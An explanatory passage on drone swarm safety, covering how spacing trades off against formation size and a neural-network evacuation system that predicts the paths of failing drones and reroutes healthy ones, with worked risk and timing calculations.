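More space between drones reduces the chance that a bad report or a failed aircraft causes a collision. In the example with ten drones, an 8-metre error brought two drones to within 4 metres of each other. With 20 metres between drones, the same error would have left those two 12 metres apart. But the row would have grown from 108 to 180 metres, which might put some drones out of radio or camera range. Spacing also doesn't stop a false heading or malicious code from spreading.

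Drones in a light show cannot always fly farther apart, because they have to form detailed pictures. Park and colleagues designed their evacuation system for this case, to stop falling drones from bringing down healthy ones.

One system divides the airspace into small cubes and time into short steps. When a drone fails, a neural network uses the drone's movements just before the failure to predict many paths it could take. If a cube lies on 20 of 100 predicted paths at a given moment, the estimated risk there is 20 per cent. The system sends drones in danger to parking areas that none of the predicted paths cross, and diverts others that would otherwise enter the danger zone.

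The safest route may not be the shortest. Suppose a direct route crosses two cubes with risks of 10 and 20 per cent. The probability of getting through is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. A detour through four cubes with a risk of 5 per cent each gives 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so the system would choose the detour. Once the falling drones have landed or left the area, spare drones that had been flying with their lights off replace them in the picture.

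Park and colleagues trained the neural network in a simulator calibrated with data from real drones. The simulated drones dropped, landed under control or returned to the launch site. The researchers report that the system did better than simpler strategies in preliminary experiments, but give no figures. The spare drones add cost and take up space that evacuating drones might need.

Drones below may also have too little time to evacuate. A drone in free fall reaches a layer 3 metres below in about 0.8 seconds. In that time, a drone that starts at rest and accelerates at 4 metres per second squared moves only about 1.2 metres, and less if the system first has to detect the failure, predict the fall and plan the routes. Evacuation is therefore more likely to save drones several layers below than those in the layer directly underneath.

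The system starts only after it receives a failure alert. A drone that keeps flying with a false position may never trigger it, and if that drone later falls, the system's predictions may start from the wrong place. A false alert could also send healthy drones across a crowded formation. Checking the alert against a second source would make the system safer, as it would with an accusation, but each check leaves the drones less time to move.
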